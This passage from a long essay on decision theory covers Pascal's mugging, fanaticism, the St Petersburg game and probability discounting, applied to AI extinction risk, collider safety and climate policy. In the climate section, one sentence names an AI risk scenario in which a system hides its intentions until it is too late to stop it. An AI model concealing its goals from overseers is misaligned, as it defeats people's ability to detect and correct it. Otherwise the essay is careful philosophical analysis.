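The very rough claim still has almost no effect. But when the error falls to 100, the donor with the heavy-tailed prior accepts the claim nearly in full, while the other donor hardly changes their estimate. An even heavier tail makes rough claims dangerous again. If the chance of exceeding *x* falls only as 1/√*x*, the adjusted value keeps growing as the claim grows, so a mugger can win by promising more.

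Toby Ord made a similar objection in the comments on the post. He agreed that donors should adjust estimates, but thought that neither a bell curve nor its logarithmic version was right for the mugging. He noted that real aid programmes don't fit the pattern exactly. Some do harm, and some save nearly as much money as they cost, which makes their value per dollar almost unlimited. Karnofsky answered that most of his argument did not depend on the shape of the curve. He was right that the preference for solid evidence doesn't depend on the shape, but the claim that larger promises always count for less does.

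There is also no agreed way to choose the prior. Another commenter, David Barry, took one published estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that it described a charity in the top 5% of its kind. A typical charity of that kind would then save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% differ by a factor of 10,000, but for about $260 if they differ by a factor of ten. GiveWell admits in its post that it can't give the right prior for charities, and Karnofsky preferred to rely on openly stated intuition. That may be sensible for a donor, but Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept that kind of personal judgement as a basis for law.

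Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, shows that allowing for one's own errors can raise the estimate of a small probability as well as lower it. In one example, some muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and an equal number have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, but the victim can't tell them apart. The victim should therefore use the average, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, whatever their first guess. That means halving a guess of 10⁻¹⁶ but multiplying a guess of 10⁻²⁰ by 5,000. Russell finds that in more realistic models the discount for error can be large but is always finite, so a large enough offer still outweighs it.

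### When doubt raises a risk

Scientists who declare something safe may be wrong too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the risk if the report's argument is sound. A reader also has to allow for the chance that it isn't:

risk = (risk if sound × chance it is sound) + (risk if flawed × chance it is flawed).

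Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and in that case a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe. Then

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

which is a thousand times the risk in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

The chance that a risk assessment is seriously flawed is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and his co-authors cite a statistical estimate that biomedical journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading journals. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong in about 1–2% of cases, even though lives depend on them. A risk assessment can also fail because its model leaves something out or because the underlying theory is wrong. When Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, no one knew that radioactive decay heats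 it.

Doubt about an argument can raise or lower an extreme estimate, moving it towards whatever a person would believe without the argument. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction by AI at one in ten million, but grants a 10% chance that the reasoning is wrong and a 1% risk if it is. The sceptic's overall estimate should then be about one in a thousand. An alarmed researcher who argues for 90%, but grants a 30% chance of being wrong and a 5% risk in that case, should come down to about 65%. An estimate near 10% may hardly change.

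People also disagree about whether to use the mean when the probability itself is uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor note that when forecasters have a wide range in mind, the usual scoring rules reward them for reporting its mean, which may be well above the figure they find most plausible. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, warns that "means are misleading" when the probabilities in a chain are uncertain by orders of magnitude, and gives a best estimate of about 1.6%. A reader who wants to know what will probably happen may prefer the median, but a government deciding what to spend needs the mean, as does a donor faced with Matthews's range of guesses. If the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, the mean is about 5%, and among a hundred separate technologies with those odds, about five would end in catastrophe.

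The weakest figure in Ord and colleagues' example is the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. They chose one in a thousand for illustration and concede that such numbers are very hard to estimate. Karnofsky objected to their defense that even a 10% chance of their method being right would raise the estimate from 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻⁷. A mugger can use the same reasoning to inflate any promise. But the stakes of a planetary disaster, unlike those the mugger invents, don't depend on who describes them.

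### The atmosphere and the colliders

In 1942 scientists on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion could set off a nuclear reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could release it, and the first test went ahead in 1945. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* presents this episode as a model for people who warn about AI, including Amodei, who wrote in September 2026 that AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. It argues that once a calculation includes extinction, almost any sacrifice to avoid it seems acceptable.

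The episode also supports the people issuing the warnings. The physicists had no evidence that the air would burn, but they still checked before the test. Someone who applied that rule to AI would ask companies for a calculation showing that their next system was safe. No one can supply one, because no theory of advanced AI is as reliable as the physics Bethe used. The lack of a theory therefore makes assurances of safety as hard to justify as the warnings.

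Even estimates based on good physics can be wrong. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons but got 15, because they had neglected the reactions of one form of lithium, which turned out to supply most of the energy. The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew.

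Particle colliders have had the most thorough safety reviews of this kind. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened on Long Island, some people feared that it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists reasoned that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars, and one influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, and if each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the estimated risk.

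The argument did have a flaw. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only live on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this with a model of when planets form and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. The discovery of the flaw supports Ord and colleagues' claim that experts miss things, but correcting it did not reveal a greater danger.

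The worry about the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was that it might create a black hole. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, cosmic rays would already have made similar ones, which would probably have kept their electric charge and stopped inside ordinary matter. If that was also wrong, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers still see. Several independent arguments are much safer than one. If two each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million.

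Ord and colleagues still wanted stronger evidence that the collider was safe. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from it, the risk of it killing all 6.5 billion people then alive had to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if there was only a one-in-10,000 chance that the safety case was flawed, the risk of catastrophe given a flaw had to be under 0.15%, and nobody had shown that it was that low. The collider started anyway and has done no harm, but that would have been the most likely result even if the risk had been one in a thousand.

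Their practical advice also applies to AI. They recommend that different teams repeat the calculations, that one group try to prove the danger while another assesses it neutrally, and that scientists test risk models against smaller, more frequent accidents.

### Weitzman, Nordhaus and the climate

Economists have argued over the same problem in climate policy. In 2009 Martin Weitzman of Harvard pointed out that scientists can't learn much about the worst possible warming from a limited record. Even if temperatures follow a bell curve, nobody knows exactly how wide it is. Allowing for that uncertainty fattens the tail of the distribution, so extreme outcomes remain likely enough to dominate the calculation.

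Suppose, to simplify, that each worse disaster is ten times less likely than the last and leaves people with a tenth of the income. On one common economic assumption, an extra dollar is worth a hundred times more to someone with a tenth of the income. Each further disaster therefore adds ten times as much as the previous one to the expected value of a dollar saved for the future, and the total has no limit. If each disaster were instead a thousand times less likely than the last, the additions would shrink and the total would be finite. Weitzman called the unlimited case a "dismal theorem". He concluded that ordinary cost-benefit analysis could give a false impression of precision, because the answer depends on how bad people assume the worst case could be. He did not conclude that societies should spend everything on the climate.

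William Nordhaus of Yale replied that the theorem depends on two special assumptions, that the tail is fat enough and that the loss of well-being grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Anyone who accepted the second assumption would give up almost anything to remove a tiny chance of ruin, and people don't behave like that. Capping the loss removes the infinity. Nordhaus also found that his own climate model produced a catastrophe only if several things went wrong together, including a failure to change policy as the danger became clearer.

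The last reply is weaker for AI. Warming takes decades and people can measure it as it happens, but in some of the AI scenarios that worry researchers most, a system hides its intentions until it is too late to stop it. Capping the loss works equally well for AI, though, and the calculations that count only the eight billion people now alive already do this.

### Policy without a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger. They still want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. Kapoor and colleagues (2025) list measures of this kind in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*: keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own, requiring developers to be open about their work, bringing in independent auditors,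 and building up the state's ability to track the technology. An auditor who finds a security hole, for example, may prevent ordinary fraud whether or not AI could ever kill everyone.

For costlier measures, a government may only need to know whether the risk reduction is above some threshold, such as the 0.0085 percentage points that would justify spending 1% of American GDP for a year. A reader commenting on Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies. Disagreement among experts matters much less if nearly all their estimates fall on the same side of the threshold. But Narayanan and Kapoor think the low threshold makes this approach dangerous, because a made-up 1% would be enough to justify drastic action.

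Others appeal to the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of proof is no reason to delay protection against a serious threat. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that the strong form of the principle forbids everything, including precautions, because precautions carry risks too. A pause in AI development, for example, might delay new medicines or let a less careful country take the lead. Ord and colleagues answer a simpler version of the objection, that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil in case it caused a catastrophe. They reply that no known mechanism connects a pencil to the end of the world, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous, and the two fears cancel out. This reply is less useful for AI, because there are plausible ways for both development and delay to end badly.

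AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to putting "speculative" risks in a separate category and then giving them low priority. A commenter under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay similarly asked why a policy should have to be good if the risk is negligible but not if it is high. A government that adopts only measures it would want at zero risk makes the same choices as one that is certain the risk is zero, and Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody has the evidence for that certainty.

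## Whether a tiny chance can outweigh a certain good

Even a donor who knew every probability exactly would have to decide how much weight to give the smallest ones. Mathematicians ran into this problem about three centuries ago while studying a gambling game.

### The St Petersburg game

Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The player wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on, with the prize doubling each time. The chance that the game ends on toss *n* is 1/2ⁿ, and the prize is then 2ⁿ dollars, so

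expected prize = ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞.

A gambler who maximizes expected winnings should therefore give everything they own for one ticket. But half of all games pay only $2, and a player who paid $1,000 would come out ahead in only one of every 512 games on average. The gambler also values the ticket above any prize it could win, since its expected value is infinite and every prize is finite.

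A real casino would run out of money. If it could pay at most 2³⁰ dollars, or about a billion, a ticket would be worth only $31. This limit makes the game harmless in practice, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the gambler's reasoning. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that an extra dollar matters less to people the more money they have. If each doubling of the prize adds the same amount of satisfaction, the game is worth no more than a sure $4 to someone with no other money.

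Larger prizes make the problem return, as Karl Menger pointed out in 1934. On Bernoulli's assumption, prizes of $4, $16, $256, $65,536 and so on bring 2, 4, 8 and 16 units of satisfaction, and the expected total is infinite again. A gambler can avoid this only if there is a limit to how much satisfaction money can bring. There may well be such a limit for money, but it is harder to believe there is one for the value of saving lives. Tarsney argues in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) that if a good life adds the same value to the world however many others there are, then the value of the world has no upper limit.

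### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky described a more troubling version in 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to kill a number of people too large to write out in ordinary digits. However unlikely the victim finds the threat, the stranger can make up for it by naming a larger number.

In Bostrom's version, from 2009, the mugger has forgotten to bring a weapon, so he has to bargain. He asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with something worth more. Pascal doubts him, so the mugger raises his offer. If Pascal thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the man will keep his word, a promise worth more than a quadrillion wallets is enough to outweigh the doubt. The real Pascal had argued that people should live as believers because heaven is infinitely good, but the mugger needs to promise only a large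 finite reward.

Pascal could apply Karnofsky's adjustment, which can give larger promises less weight. That may be a good reason to keep his wallet, but it doesn't help someone who has already allowed for all the evidence and still faces a tiny chance of an enormous good.

### What fanaticism means

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines fanaticism precisely. For any probability *ε* above zero, and any finite value *v*, there is a finite value *V* such that

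a chance *ε* of *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than *v* for certain.

The definition leaves open how large *V* has to be. For someone who maximizes expected value, anything above *v*/*ε* is enough, so a one-in-a-million chance beats saving 100 people for certain if it would save more than 100 million. A more cautious person can also be a fanatic. Someone who maximizes the expected square root of the number of lives saved would also take the one-in-a-million chance, but only if it would save more than 100 trillion people.

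Fanaticism about losses is the corresponding view that a person should accept a certain loss to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently greater one. People often make mild choices of this kind. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) begins with Kayla, who has a slight cough, probably from an allergy. She skips her mother's birthday party in case it is Covid and she infects her grandfather. She knows that she is almost certainly disappointing her mother for nothing, yet her decision seems right.

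The thesis itself is much harder to accept. Tarsney imagines a choice between a gamble and a guaranteed future of justice and happiness lasting hundreds of millions of years. The gamble has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of leading to an even better future, and otherwise it immediately kills everything on Earth. A fanatic has to take the gamble if the better future is good enough.

Wilkinson replies that people's intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These results are good reasons to distrust a vague feeling that some chance is too small to matter. They are less helpful against Tarsney's example, because people there are objecting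 to near-certain annihilation, a probability they understand.

### The devil's trades

The main argument for fanaticism is built from steps that are meant to be impossible to refuse. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that has a 99.9% chance of giving ten years, which is a very good trade. He then offers a hundred years at a probability of 0.999², and keeps going, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

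| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | just under 50% |
| 13,809 | 10¹³⁸⁰⁹ | just under one in a million |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than one in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks better than keeping the current ticket. If the last ticket is therefore better than the first, the dying person should give up a certain year of life for almost no chance of living any longer. The devil could keep offering trades until the chance was as small as he liked. He could also use smaller steps or a different prize, such as saving lives. Someone who thinks one person can benefit only so much from extra years might still want to save ten times as many people.

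There are only three ways to respond, and Beckstead and Thomas name a type of theory after each:

- A reckless theory accepts the conclusion. However good a certain payoff is, and however small a probability is, some larger payoff at that probability is better. This is fanaticism under another name.
- A timid theory rejects one of the trades. At some point a slight fall in the probability of a payoff matters so much that no increase in its size, however vast, can make up for it.
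- A non-transitive theory accepts every trade and rejects the conclusion. It allows the second ticket to be better than the first, and the third better than the second, without the third being better than the first.

Nobody can avoid all three. If a large enough prize always makes up for a slight fall in probability, then there is always another trade worth accepting. If the ranking is also transitive, the end result of a long series of these trades must be better than the starting point. That means recklessly preferring a tiny chance of an enormous prize to a certain good.

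The names "timid" and "reckless" come from ordinary faults. In the Global Priorities Institute's summary, a timid person stays at home and runs out of toilet paper because a car might hit them on the way to the shops. A reckless person borrows £20,000 from a loan shark to pay for a party, expecting to win the lottery tomorrow.

### What each answer costs

People whose preferences are not transitive can lose money through a series of trades, even though they prefer what they get in each one. Suppose someone prefers each ticket to the one before it, but prefers the first to the last. They would pay the devil a small fee for each trade and another to get the first ticket back, ending up with what they started with and less money. Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave the option of rejecting transitivity to others, though they are not inclined to accept it.

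Recklessness has a different drawback when infinite goods are possible. A reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to every finite good, as in Pascal's original argument about heaven. Recklessness can also follow from uncertainty about which theory is right. Beckstead and Thomas argue that someone who weighs theories by their probabilities, as one weighs outcomes, must be reckless if they give recklessness even slight credence.

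Timidity has a difficulty, although it may seem the safest choice because it requires declining only one of the devil's offers. Suppose that a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people, and a timid person thinks this at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number. An engineer offers to change the machinery so that, if the raffle succeeds, there is a 99% chance that it saves 10,000 people and a 1% chance that it malfunctions and saves only 999. The changed raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of saving 999, which is clearly an improvement.

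The engineer then proposes another change that raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 changes like these, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people, and the machinery saves nobody if it malfunctions. The timid person must reject at least one of these changes. Yet each change loses at most one life, and only if the machinery malfunctions, while it multiplies by ten a benefit that is 99 times as likely as a malfunction. This is the strongest case against timidity, because the timid person must turn down an improvement that is much harder to refuse than one of the devil's tickets.

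### Ancient Egypt and distant galaxies

Other arguments for fanaticism try to show that anyone who rejects it must care about things that should make no difference. In the 1980s Parfit objected that, under some theories of population, whether a couple should have children depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson adapts the objection to gambles.

A simple example shows how Egypt could matter. Suppose a donor scores a world with *x* good lives, past and present, as *x*/(*x* + 1 million). The score rises with every life but never reaches 1, so the donor is not a fanatic. They can add 1,000 good lives for certain or take a one-in-2,000 chance of adding a trillion. If there have been no other good lives, the certain option adds about 0.001 to the score and the gamble adds about 0.0005, so the donor should take the certain option. If three million Egyptians had good lives, however,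 the certain option adds only about 0.00006 and the gamble about 0.00013. The donor should then gamble, even though people today face the same chances in both cases.

Beckstead and Thomas find a similar problem with distant galaxies, and it affects every timid theory that counts lives there as well as here. Consider a 10% chance of creating a trillion good lives, and a one-in-a-billion chance of creating a thousand. The chance of a trillion is obviously better. Now suppose that a thousand good lives will also exist in another galaxy, in exactly those cases where the trillion-life project succeeds. Counting everyone, the choice is between

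- a 10% chance of a trillion and one thousand lives, and
- a 10.0000001% chance of one thousand lives.

A timid person who believes that nothing can make up for that slight fall in probability must say that the trillion-life project is no better. This reverses an easy decision because of the other galaxy, which nobody here can affect. A given timid person might judge correctly with these numbers but will misjudge a similar case with different ones.

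Wilkinson also describes a conflict between what some opponents of fanaticism prefer now and what they know they would prefer later. Suppose a donor doesn't know how many good lives people led in the ancient Indus Valley. Some theories that reject fanaticism imply that the donor should choose a long shot while uncertain, but the safe bet after learning the answer, whatever it is. It would be odd to know this and still choose the long shot.

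His remaining argument concerns scale. A person might choose a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people over saving one for certain, but refuse the same odds when both numbers are a trillion times larger. Wilkinson thinks the answers should match because the proportions are identical. An opponent of fanaticism could avoid the inconsistency by treating some chance as too small to be better than even a trivial certain good. But as the Global Priorities Institute explains in its summary of his paper, there must then be two probabilities, as close together as one likes, where even a huge benefit at the lower probability is no better than a tiny benefit at the higher one. For example, a 1% chance of preventing a headache might be at least as good as a 0.9999% chance of saving a billion lives.

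That last result is absurd, but it isn't absurd to treat large and small stakes differently. People do this when they gamble with ten dollars but insure their house, and they may reasonably do the same when many lives are at risk. The arguments about Egypt and the galaxies are therefore more important, since they depend only on the premise that people should ignore what they can't affect.

### Equal chances for every person

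Tarsney's book gives another argument for fanaticism. He finds it more compelling than the argument from a series of trades, but he rejects both. In a simplified version of the argument, a doctor has 1,000 dying patients and can use one of two drugs. A reliable drug will save one patient, chosen at random. An experimental drug has a one-in-1,000 chance of saving them all, and otherwise saves nobody.

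Every patient has a one-in-1,000 chance of survival with either drug. If the doctor should care only about each patient's prospects, the two drugs are equally good, and the experimental one becomes better if it would also save someone else. The same reasoning applies to a million patients and a one-in-a-million chance, or to any smaller chance with enough patients. This leads to fanaticism without assuming that people should multiply values by probabilities.

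A doctor might still prefer the reliable drug, to make sure somebody survives. Tarsney defends this kind of preference with a story about a black hole that will destroy the Earth or throw it out of orbit in 50 years. People can build only one of two spaceships to take a few survivors to another star. Which design works depends on which of two equally likely theories of physics is true. Under the theory that makes the first ship work, the universe is so large that it almost certainly contains millions of other civilizations. Under the other theory, there is probably no other intelligent life.

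Each person's chances are the same whichever ship they build. But Tarsney thinks it is reasonable to choose the second, because then there will almost certainly be a civilization somewhere. With the first ship, there is a 50% chance that intelligent life will disappear for good.

If he is right, then a decision here may sometimes depend on distant galaxies, which weakens the case against timidity. The story is less helpful to someone who wants to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were before choosing between two charities. People may care whether any civilization will survive, but that doesn't explain why more good lives in the past should make them more willing to gamble today.

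### Stochastic dominance and Russell's two lotteries

The case against fanaticism relies on stochastic dominance, a principle that nearly all decision theorists accept. It holds that one option is better than another if, for every level of value, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a higher chance.

Suppose one project saves 10 people if a coin lands heads and 20 if it lands tails, while another saves 20 on heads and 5 on tails. Both have a 50% chance of saving 20 people, but only the first is certain to save at least 10. The first therefore dominates, even though the second does better on heads. Tarsney accepts the principle because, whatever result someone hopes for, the dominating option gives them at least as good a chance of getting it.

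Russell uses this principle against the argument from distant galaxies. The argument assumes separability, which means adding the same distant events to two options never changes which is better. Russell's counterexample begins with a lottery, *W*, that works like the St Petersburg game but creates 2, 4, 8 and so on happy lives instead of paying dollars. Another lottery, *X*, has the same chances but creates one fewer life in each case (1, 3, 7 and so on). *W* dominates *X*, so *W* is better. *W* is also better than a third lottery, *Y*, which has the same chances and prizes as *X*.

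Now suppose that *W* happens both here and in a distant galaxy, with the same result, so the total is twice *W*'s result. By separability, this must be better than having *X* here and *Y* there, because it is better in each place. But *X* and *Y* can both depend on *W*'s result and one extra coin toss. If the extra coin lands heads, *X* creates one life and *Y* creates one fewer than twice *W*'s result. If it lands tails, *X* and *Y* swap numbers. The table shows the number of lives when *W* creates 2, 4 or 8, and the pattern continues.

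| | Heads, *W* = 2 | Heads, *W* = 4 | Heads, *W* = 8 | Tails, *W* = 2 | Tails, *W* = 4 | Tails, *W* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *X* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| *Y* | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *X* + *Y* | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Twice *W* | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

*X* and *Y* each still have a one-half chance of creating one life, a one-quarter chance of creating three, and so on. Yet together they always create as many lives as two copies of *W*. If only the number of happy lives matters, two copies of *W* would have to be better than something identical to them. So anyone who accepts stochastic dominance must deny that separability always holds.

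A fanatic can save the galaxy argument by limiting separability to lotteries with finitely many possible results, which is all the argument needs. Tarsney is suspicious of this kind of repair. People believed that distant events were irrelevant because nobody here can affect them, and that reason applies however many results a lottery has. But many rules that hold for finite quantities fail for infinite ones, so the repair isn't unreasonable. Russell finds the same weakness in Wilkinson's argument about what people would prefer after learning more, because its general principle also conflicts with fanaticism. He doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and he calls every consistent view "very strange".

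### How a fanatic ends up with less

Tarsney describes a sequence of choices in which a fanatic does worse for certain. It uses three lotteries, each of which involves tossing a coin until it lands tails. The numbers of lives here are chosen for someone who maximizes expected lives saved.

| Lottery | Lives saved if it takes 1 toss | 2 tosses | 3 tosses | Each further toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
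| Large blue | 8 | 16 | 32 | doubles the number |
| Small blue | 4 | 8 | 16 | doubles the number |
| Green | 2 | 4 | 8 | doubles the number |

Both blue lotteries use the same coin, so the large one always saves twice as many people as the small one. The green lottery uses a separate coin. The fanatic first chooses a blue lottery. If they choose the small one, they must keep its result. If they choose the large one, they see the result and can then exchange it for the green lottery.

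The green lottery has an infinite expected value, whereas any result of the large blue lottery is finite, so the fanatic will trade any such result for the green lottery. If the large blue lottery is about to save 1,024 people, the fanatic will give that up, even though the green lottery has a 511 in 512 chance of saving fewer.

A fanatic who plans ahead knows that choosing the large blue lottery means ending up with the green one. The small blue lottery dominates the green one, so they choose the small blue lottery. However the coin lands, they save half as many people as they would have by choosing the large blue lottery and keeping the result.

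Any fanatic who accepts stochastic dominance and transitivity will face this problem if the prizes grow fast enough, even if they don't rely on expected value. The problem also shows why Wilkinson's complaint applies to fanatics. Before the toss, the fanatic thinks the large blue lottery is better than the green one, but knows they will think the opposite once they learn the result, whatever it is.

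A fanatic could avoid the trap by deciding at the start to keep the result and sticking to that decision. Tarsney asks why a person should follow an earlier decision when, after careful thought, they now prefer something else. He thinks a fanatic would do better to accept the loss, because even a rational person can't always avoid such traps when there are infinitely many possibilities.

That reply has some force. If the green lottery stopped at 2³⁰ lives, it would be worth only 31 lives in expectation. The fanatic would then keep any result of 32 or more, and would be right to choose the large blue lottery. So the trap works only if the prizes have no limit. But a fanatic cannot easily dismiss unlimited prizes as unrealistic, because their own thesis requires that every tiny probability can be outweighed by a large enough prize.

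### How an anti-fanatic goes in circles

The trap doesn't prove anti-fanaticism, the stronger claim that everyone must refuse such gambles. In its narrow form, anti-fanaticism requires people to prefer at least some certain good to a small enough chance of any prize, however large. Tarsney objects that this narrow thesis covers too few cases to satisfy people who find fanaticism repellent, though he does not object to anyone having the preference it requires.

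In practice, people almost never choose between a certain good and a tiny chance of a larger one. A voter's candidate, for example, usually has a substantial chance of winning anyway, and one vote raises it slightly. Suppose the choice is between saving one person for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of saving two million. Someone who would save the one person would presumably do the same if the two million already had a 50% chance of survival and the gamble would raise it by one in a million. A general anti-fanatic always prefers a sufficiently large certain improvement to a sufficiently small shift in probability, whatever the starting probability.

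In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) shows that such a person's preferences are circular. The argument, which he repeats in the book, works for any threshold but is easiest to see with a large one. Suppose an anti-fanatic always prefers one unit of certain improvement to a 25% shift in probability, however much is at stake. A unit might be 20 happy years added to someone's life. The table shows the number of units in four equally likely cases.

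| Option | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After 1 change | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| After 2 changes | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| After 3 changes | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| After 4 changes | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each change adds one unit in every case but takes five away in one of them. The anti-fanatic welcomes each change because the gain is certain and the loss has only a 25% chance of happening. After four changes, they have four units whatever happens, instead of the original five. They must prefer five units to four, and therefore the first row to the last, even though they preferred each row to the one above it.

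Someone who ignores only differences in probability below one in a million would also end up worse off than they started, though it would take a million cases and a million changes. Most of the long shots that people want to ignore therefore can't be ignored together, because enough of them add up to a certain loss.

The argument also assumes that preferences should not go in circles, that a better certain outcome is preferable to a worse one, and that any outcome could be at least slightly better. The last assumption does not require value to be unlimited, since each improvement could add less than the one before. These assumptions are weaker than any that the arguments for fanaticism rely on.

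An anti-fanatic can accept the circle but point out that it may be extremely long. If they ignore differences in probability below one in 10¹⁵, the circle has at least 10¹⁵ steps, so a swindler would have trouble exploiting it. Tarsney grants that this makes the circle easier to accept, but he still considers it a serious problem. It is hard to see how each change can give someone a good reason to move down the table if they would rather be back at the top.

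Rules that cap the value of outcomes or discount unlikely extremes usually avoid circular preferences, but only by giving up anti-fanaticism in its general form. A person who follows them may refuse a one-in-a-million chance of a vast good when the alternative is certain, yet make a large sacrifice to raise the probability of that good from 50% by one in a million. Tarsney concludes that rationality rules out both full fanaticism and full anti-fanaticism, but allows a range of attitudes in between.

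## Rules that give tiny probabilities less weight

Under Tarsney's conclusion, people may give tiny probabilities less weight than expected value requires, as long as they don't take this to the extreme. Philosophers and mathematicians have proposed several rules for doing this, which are easiest to compare by applying them all to the same choice.

A fund can pay for malaria prevention, which will give 1,000 people good lives for certain, or spend the same money on a project that lowers the risk of human extinction. Without the project the risk is 10%. If humanity survives, 10²⁴ people will have good lives in the future. The project may lower the risk by 1 in 100, by 1 in a million, or by 1 in 10²⁰, which is roughly the chance of tossing 66 heads in a row. The expected gains are

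- 10⁻² × 10²⁴ = 10²² lives,
- 10⁻⁶ × 10²⁴ = 10¹⁸ lives, and
- 10⁻²⁰ × 10²⁴ = 10,000 lives.

A fund that maximizes expected value therefore chooses the project every time, even when it is almost certain to achieve nothing.

### Treating small chances as zero

The oldest proposal is to treat a small enough probability as zero. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* recounts that Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714 to resolve the St Petersburg paradox. Philosophers now call it Nicolausian discounting. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, which was about the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die in the next 24 hours. He thought that such men did not worry about this risk.

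Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people who always maximize expected utility will sometimes be very likely to end up "poor and on death's door", for no good reason. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) gives Monton's suggested threshold for ignoring an outcome as a probability of 1 in two quadrillion. A player who uses that threshold ignores every result of the St Petersburg game after about the 50th toss, so a ticket is worth about $50 instead of an infinite sum.

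Buffon's threshold is 200 billion times as high as Monton's, and much of the dispute over AI donations concerns probabilities between the two. If a $1,000 donation lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in a billion, a donor who follows Buffon should ignore the effect, but one who follows Monton should count it in full. Monton's rule therefore dismisses Pascal's mugger without settling whether to give to AI safety. In the fund's case, Buffon's threshold allows the project only if it lowers the risk by 1 in 100, while Monton's also allows it at 1 in a million.

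Nicholas Smith defended discounting in 2014 by arguing that making decisions is a practical activity, and no practical activity demands infinite precision. A carpenter who cuts a table leg a hair too short has done nothing wrong. This is a good reply to the claim that a rational person must consider every possibility, however remote. But the precision a job requires depends on what is at stake, and an error that is harmless in a table leg may be dangerous in a jet engine. Under a fixed threshold, people ignore the same probabilities no matter how much they could lose.

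### Dividing a risk into pieces

A threshold also gives different results depending on how someone describes the danger. Suppose a country faces a 1% risk of catastrophe, which could happen in 10,000 ways, each with a probability of one in a million. An official who ignores any probability below 1 in 100,000 and considers each way separately would conclude that there is no risk. A colleague who uses the same threshold but treats the catastrophe as a single 1% risk would have to act. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that theories which ignore improbable states cannot avoid this dependence on how people divide up the possibilities.

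Yoaav Isaacs raised a related objection in a 2016 reply to Smith. He argued that people who ignore improbable outcomes must either violate dominance reasoning or be willing to take great risks for tiny rewards. The first official, for instance, would license a factory that brought in one dollar and created the whole 1% risk, because each way it could cause the catastrophe was too unlikely to count.

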